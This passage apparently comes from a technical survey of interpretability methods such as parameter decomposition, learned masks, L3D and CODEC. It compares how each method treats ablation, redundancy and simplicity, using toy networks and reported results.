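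Replacing a part changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while removing it changes the score by its contribution on one input. Here, replacement changes the score by 1.5 and removal changes it by 0.5. In general, neither change limits the size of the other, so a part can be unnecessary even when replacing it succeeds, and important even when removing it does no harm.

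The important distinction is between replacing an activation with its value on another input and removing its contribution, not between activations and weights as such. Khemais also proves that removing a direction from a single component's activation has the same effect as removing it from the component's output weights. In five small trained networks, the results of the two removals differed by less than 0.00001.

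These networks were transformers trained on a lookup task. Each input listed keys with their values, then gave a marker and one more token. The marker determined whether that token was the key to look up or a fixed substitute for it. In one such network, replacing the first MLP block's output with the output it produced under the other marker flipped the answer 85% of the time. Removing the corresponding directions from the block's weights left 57% of answers correct. Removal still caused many errors, but it made this part of the network look much less important than replacement did.

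Khemais also tested 39 combinations of removals across the five networks. In a real network, the remaining parts can respond to a removal, which the additive theory ignores. The larger this response was, the less often the theory predicted the network's answer (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed when Khemais applied it to all 39.

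Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, then compared replacing and removing the same six components of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five indirect-object examples. The effects differed on every example, by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the original score. This confirms that the choice of operation matters in a real language model. But such a model may also repair itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap the additive theory explains.

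### How the reward for few pieces drops a duplicate

Parameter decomposition can mistake a redundant mechanism for an unused one because it relies on removal. Rewarding decompositions that need few pieces makes this problem worse. In the example with A and B, suppose that importances are either 0 or 1, as VPD's mostly are, and that each piece marked as important adds 0.01 to the loss.

| Important pieces | Worst permitted ablation | Reconstruction loss | Penalty | Total |
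|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A only | Remove B | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Neither | Remove both | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Keeping one mechanism and dropping the other gives the lowest total, as it does for any penalty between about 0.0024 and 0.69 per piece. The loss is the same whether A or B is kept, so different runs may keep different ones.

The mechanistic faithfulness that Bushnaq and colleagues require doesn't prevent this, just as an adversarial search can't reveal an OR gate's missing connections. If A counts as important, the test runs the network only with A alone and with A and B together, and both cases pass. The test removes both mechanisms only if both count as unimportant.

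The requirement does prevent the worse mistake of dropping both mechanisms, if the search is good enough. With random masks on A and B, the average loss is only about 0.025, because at least one mechanism usually remains strong enough. A penalty of 0.03 per piece would therefore favour dropping both. An adversarial search finds the masks that give a loss of 0.69, which outweighs the penalty for keeping one mechanism.

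Varied data can also help. If the network needs B on texts where A is inactive, a full decomposition has to include B, even if it still marks B as unimportant wherever A is active. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to look redundant on a narrow selection of the data. Targeted decomposition (tPD) explains only chosen inputs, so it is more likely to drop B and leave it in the residual component.

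### A test for missing duplicates

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for missed backups by removing each piece first from the full model, then from a reduced model containing only the active pieces. If the decomposition has missed a backup, the removal should do more damage in the reduced model. In the example, removing A from the full model raises the loss by 0.002, but removing it from a circuit that contains only A raises the loss by about 0.69.

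They flagged a piece if removing it increased the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one. The first condition is necessary because the two increases are no longer comparable once an ablation seriously disrupts the full model.

The test was checked on a toy transformer with deliberate duplicates. The transformer had two attention layers and learned to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training, each layer was randomly switched off 40% of the time, but at least one was always left on, so both layers learned to copy. A later matrix had no duplicate. The test flagged many attention pieces, which shows that tPD had missed their equivalents in the other layer.

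For the numpy and pandas prompts in the 12-layer model, the test showed no sign of missing mechanisms. However, many of the removals did more damage in the full model than in the reduced one, so the test could not assess those pieces. It also misses backups that compensate only partly, as Rushing and Nanda found they usually do. The erasure edits on the same model are better evidence, because they would have failed if a full backup had remained in the residual component.

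The decomposition for CSS code looks less complete. The test flagged some of its pieces, and Vigouroux and Sharkey treat this as preliminary evidence that redundant mechanisms remain in the residual component. Erasing a model's knowledge of CSS would therefore require removing the known pieces and then searching again for parts that have become important, as Gong and colleagues do with attention heads.

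## What each method optimises, compared on one small example

Masks, APD, SPD, VPD and tPD all look for a few pieces that can reproduce the target model's output. They differ in what they count as a piece, which ablations they try and what they penalise.

| | Learned masks | APD | SPD | VPD | tPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Existing weights or connections | Vectors as large as the whole set of weights | Rank-one pieces of single matrices | Rank-one pieces, plus a small residual per matrix | Rank-one pieces, plus a large residual per matrix |
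| How it finds the needed units | Gradient descent on the masks | Gradient estimates of each unit's influence | A small trained predictor for each unit | One trained predictor for all units | One trained predictor for all units |
| Ablations it tests | Everything outside the mask, together | Everything outside the top k, together | Random amounts | Random and adversarial amounts | Random and adversarial on chosen inputs, random on others |
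| Sparsity term | Penalty on the share kept | None; the researcher fixes the average number, k | Penalty on total importance | Penalty on total importance | Penalty on total importance, doubled on other inputs |
| Simplicity term | None | Penalty on singular values, in place of rank | None; every unit has rank one | Penalty on frequent use; every unit has rank one | None; every unit has rank one |
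| Inputs it explains | One task | All training data | All training data | All training data | Chosen inputs |

The ablation tests get stricter from masks to VPD, but the simplicity terms don't change in one consistent direction. APD penalises rank, SPD fixes it at 1, and VPD adds a penalty on using components frequently, which tPD removes.

### One weight, two decompositions

A network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 1 turns the input 1 into the output 1. One decomposition of this weight has a single piece, {1}. Another is {1, 3, −3}, which also adds up to 1. Suppose that in this second decomposition only the 1 counts as needed. The 3 and the −3 correspond to nothing in the network, so a good criterion should rank {1} higher.

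With masks r₁ on the 3 and r₂ on the −3, the output is 1 + 3r₁ − 3r₂, and the squared error is

*9 × (r₁ − r₂)²*

Removing both pieces gives no error. If the masks are random, the average of (r₁ − r₂)² is 1/6, because each mask has a variance of 1/12 and the variances add. The average error is therefore 1.5. The worst masks keep the 3 and remove the −3, or the reverse, which gives an error of 9.

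The table also shows the total loss under SPD and VPD. It uses squared error throughout, an importance weight of 0.003 for SPD (without its one-matrix loss), and the published weights for VPD.

| | {1} | {1, 3, −3}, only the 1 needed | {1, 3, −3}, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with unneeded pieces removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error with random masks | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Error with the worst masks | 0 | 9 | 0 |
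| Total importance | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SPD's loss | 0.003 | 1.503 | 0.009 |
| VPD's loss | 0.0003 | 5.2503 | 0.0009 |

Fixed masks don't distinguish {1} from the spurious decomposition. Under SPD and VPD, marking all three pieces as needed removes the error but triples the sparsity penalty, so {1} has the lower total loss under both methods.

The comparison is a little unfair to learned masks, which can't create new pieces, so the same choice arises only if the network itself contains the three parts. Suppose three linear neurons each copy the input and pass it to the output with weights of 1, 3 and −3. A mask that keeps only the neuron with weight 1 gives the right output with the lowest sparsity penalty, but it omits two active neurons that cancel each other. SPD and VPD can instead treat the three output weights as one rank-one piece, which gives the right output by itself and leaves nothing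 over to cancel.

### How APD and tPD score

APD ranks the pieces by their attributions, which are 1, 3 and 3. With k = 1, it selects either the 3 or the −3, and the squared error is 4 or 16 respectively. With k = 2, it selects both, so the output is 0 and the error is 1. With k = 3, the error is 0, but the simplicity loss (for p = 0.9) is about 6.4, compared with 1 for the decomposition {1}. So {1} also has the lower APD loss at every k.

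The attributions are exact here, since removing the 3 changes the output by 3. APD selects the wrong piece because a large individual effect doesn't make a piece sufficient by itself.

That error exposes the spurious pieces only if they are large. In the decomposition {1, 0.1, −0.1}, APD with k = 1 selects the 1 and gets the right output. None of its losses penalises the unselected pair, so they don't favour {1} over this decomposition. Random masks give an average error of 0.0017, and the worst masks give 0.01. With 100 such pairs, APD's error is still zero, although the worst masks give an error of 100.

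For tPD, the best decomposition depends on whether 1 is a chosen input. If it is, {1} is best, as before. If it isn't, the residual component can hold the entire weight, and the best decomposition has no subcomponents.

The residual component can also cancel out leftover pieces. For example, subcomponents 1 and 3 with a residual of −3 add up to the right weight. Ablation should reveal this, as it does for the 3 and −3 above. In practice, when Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for CSS code, they found that subcomponents which were never active still interfered with the reconstruction. They added a loss computed with every subcomponent kept in full and the residual removed, which in this example would give an output of 4 and an error of 9. They also made the weights of inactive subcomponents decay towards zero.

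### What the example leaves out

The one-weight network is unusually favourable to these methods. In the 2025 paper on SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues name three conditions under which any importance penalty above zero should make the desired decomposition the best one. The loss must have no noise from sampling batches, the computer must not round numbers, and unused mechanisms must have no effect on the output. The one-weight network meets all three conditions, none of which hold for a trained language model.

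The third condition fails in networks with superposition, where 0.1 and −0.1 could be interference from two real circuits that the network isn't using on this input. Distinguishing real circuits from a made-up pair requires testing other inputs, on which real circuits would do something useful.

The example also has no nonlinearity, so each piece has the same effect whatever happens to the others. With a ReLU or a softmax, removing one piece can change the effect of another, so the size of a piece is a poor guide to how much its removal matters.

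Finally, the scores only compare finished decompositions, so they don't show whether training can get from one to the other. Suppose SPD starts at {1, 3, −3} with all three pieces marked as needed. For an importance weight of 0.003 and p = 1, the penalty lowers the importances of the 3 and the −3 only to 0.998. Random masks then cause a tiny error, which training can reduce by shrinking the pair. But the slope of the loss with respect to the pair's size is only about 0.000004. Common optimisers magnify small slopes, but noise from other parts of a large network could easily outweigh this one.

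### Gradients of the loss over weights

Some methods divide a network without using ablation to choose the pieces. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, introduced one such method, L3D, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in the weights. It learns a set of directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, by repeating these steps:

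1. For each input, take the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference.
2. Measure the difference between the two outputs, and compute its gradient g with respect to the weights.
3. Score every subnetwork by how much it contributes to g, and keep the highest 10% of scores across the batch.
4. Rebuild the gradient from the subnetworks that remain, and adjust them to reduce the relative error:

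*‖g − rebuilt g‖ / ‖g‖*

Chrisman and colleagues considered two other reference outputs. A uniform output would favour subnetworks that affect unusually high or low values, and an average output could erase real patterns in how outputs occur together.

In the one-weight network, L3D has nothing to decompose if 1 is the only input, because the reference output is also 1 and the gradient is 0. If the input 0 also occurs, its output of 0 can serve as the reference. The squared difference (w − 0)² then has a gradient of 2 at w = 1, and one subnetwork is enough to reconstruct that gradient. L3D scales every subnetwork to length 1 and treats opposite signs as equivalent, so 1, 3 and −3 all represent the same subnetwork.

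L3D therefore can't produce the cancelling pair, but it achieves this by dropping parameter faithfulness, the requirement that the subnetworks add up to the original weights. Its subnetworks show which directions matter without dividing the weights among them.

Like APD, L3D relies on gradients, so it can misjudge the effect of removing part of a network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and caps the output at 1. For an input of 1, the gradient with respect to the weight is 0, but removing the weight lowers the output from 1 to 0. Bushnaq and colleagues draw this contrast between gradients and removal in the SPD paper, where they require that unused pieces can be reduced all the way to zero.

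Chrisman and colleagues report how much of the gradient the subnetworks fail to rebuild:

| Network | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Five inputs compressed into two hidden activations | 19% |
| Ten weighted sums of ten inputs, with five hidden activations | 6.4% |
| The squares of five inputs, with four hidden layers | 32% |
| One attention block of a small language model | 40% |
| One block of a small image model | 23% |

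In the toy networks, the subnetworks matched the expected computations well. For the weighted sums, the coefficients Chrisman and colleagues recovered from the subnetworks explained 92% of the variation in the true coefficients. They attribute much of the error for the squares to keeping only 10% of the scores. With five subnetworks, that leaves an average of half a subnetwork per input.

Moving the weights along a single subnetwork mainly changed the relevant outputs. In the network that computes squares, larger moves began to change other outputs too, though by much less.

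The evidence from real models is weaker. Of 100 subnetworks in the language model's attention block, one had its largest effects on texts ending in "Thank", where it changed the prediction of "you". Another mostly affected the prediction of "a" after "Once upon". Chrisman and colleagues judged these roles by eye, did little tuning, and ran no ablation test.

### Contributions of hidden neurons

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, a method that looks for groups of the network's own neurons that affect the output together. CODEC first estimates each neuron's contribution to one number in the output, usually the score of the top class.

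CODEC usually does this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between a baseline and the real value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2, its baseline is 0, and the output is the square of the activation. The gradient rises from 0 to 4 as the activation goes from 0 to 2, so its average is 2. Multiplying that by the activation gives a contribution of 4, which equals the output. Using only the final gradient would give 8. With several neurons, the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline.

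A sparse autoencoder then looks for recurring patterns in these contributions. It minimises

*‖c − Dz‖²*

where c lists the contributions on one input, each column of D is a group of neurons called a mode, and z gives the strength of each mode. A threshold sets weak modes to zero.

Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images. They treated each channel, a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions, as one unit. The modes explained an average of 85% of the variation in contributions, and an autoencoder trained on activations explained 84% of the variation in activations. But the contribution modes corresponded more closely to image classes than the autoencoder's activation modes did, especially in the middle layers.

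Ablation served only as a later check. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did. The same approach was less effective on a vision transformer.

Melander and colleagues also studied a model of the retina, where different combinations of modes explained why the same cell responded to different visual patterns at different times.

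The ablation results are good evidence that the modes contain channels a class depends on. The ablations do not test whether the network still works when arbitrary combinations of the other channels are removed. The analysis of modes also uses only positive contributions. For the three neurons with output weights of 1, 3 and −3, the contributions correctly add up to 1, but the positive ones add up to 4. The modes would include the neuron that contributes 3 and omit the one that cancels it.

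When Melander and colleagues gave the autoencoder more capacity, the number of modes related to a class also grew, but the modes together were no more informative about the classes. They take this as a sign that the extra modes are redundant. VPD, by contrast, left extra subcomponents unused.

### No agreed measure of simplicity

In the one-weight network, the best decomposition is also the trivial one, which treats the whole network as a single piece. In a larger network, a simplicity requirement is needed to rule out the trivial decomposition, but none of these methods measures simplicity directly.

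The SPD paper defined simple components as those that span few matrices and few ranks. Its 2026 successor asks for "as little computational machinery as possible", which is closer to the aim but harder to measure. Three small computations show the difficulty:

| Computation | Non-zero weights | Rank-one pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Apply ReLU to one number | 2 | 2 |
| Turn one number into a curve with ten bends, using ten ReLU neurons | 20 | 2 |
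| Copy ten numbers unchanged | 10 | 10 |

In the curve, one matrix sends the input to all ten neurons and another combines their outputs, so each matrix has rank one. The neurons' biases determine where the curve bends, and APD and SPD do not decompose biases. If we count rank-one pieces, the curve is therefore as simple as a single ReLU, and copying is the most complex of the three, although it is the easiest to describe. If we count weights instead, the curve is the most complex, but copying is still more complex than ReLU.

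Rank can be hard to choose even when researchers design the task. Chrisman and colleagues trained a network on 30 inputs whose signs agreed within groups of five. They expected each group's subnetwork to have rank five, but subnetworks of rank one reconstructed the gradients almost as well.

VPD's penalty on frequent use helps to separate unrelated jobs that share a rank-one subcomponent, but frequency depends on the data as well as on the subcomponent. A subcomponent needed at 1,000 positions in a batch gets a penalty of about 10 per use, before weighting. If it were needed in twice as many of the batch's texts, the penalty would rise to about 11 per use, even though its computation would be the same.

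In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues suggested starting instead from a variant of the local learning coefficient. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which studies how loosely training determines a network's weights. It measures how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the allowed extra loss decreases.

Suppose that changing one weight by δ raises the loss by δ², while changing another by δ raises it by δ⁴. If we tolerate a rise in loss of up to 0.0001, the first weight can change by up to 0.01 and the second by up to 0.1. In general, the largest acceptable changes are the tolerance raised to the powers ½ and ¼, and these exponents are the learning coefficients. The second weight counts as half as complex as the first because it needs less precision. Braun and colleagues hoped that a complexity measure of this kind would not depend on how a network spreads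 a computation across layers, but they called the idea speculative.

The argument for VPD's logarithm uses a closely related number, the exponent n, which determines how fast the damage grows with an error in a subcomponent. For a single weight, 1/n is the learning coefficient. But the argument assumes the same n for every subcomponent, so VPD's penalty reflects differences in frequency but not in how precisely each computation must be set.

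Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) identify a more basic gap. VPD optimises for a short description of the weights the network uses on an input, but researchers want a short description of the computation those weights perform. The two descriptions can differ in length because a few weights can interact through many neurons in complicated ways, and a large matrix can perform a simple operation such as copying.

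Measuring the complexity of a computation therefore requires studying how pieces interact at the nonlinear parts of a network. Bushnaq and colleagues' preliminary analysis of the MLP neurons in their language model suggests that subcomponents tend to interact more simply there than they could in the worst case, though the evidence is far from definitive. They speculate that the ablation losses cause this, because it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if they all depend on one another.
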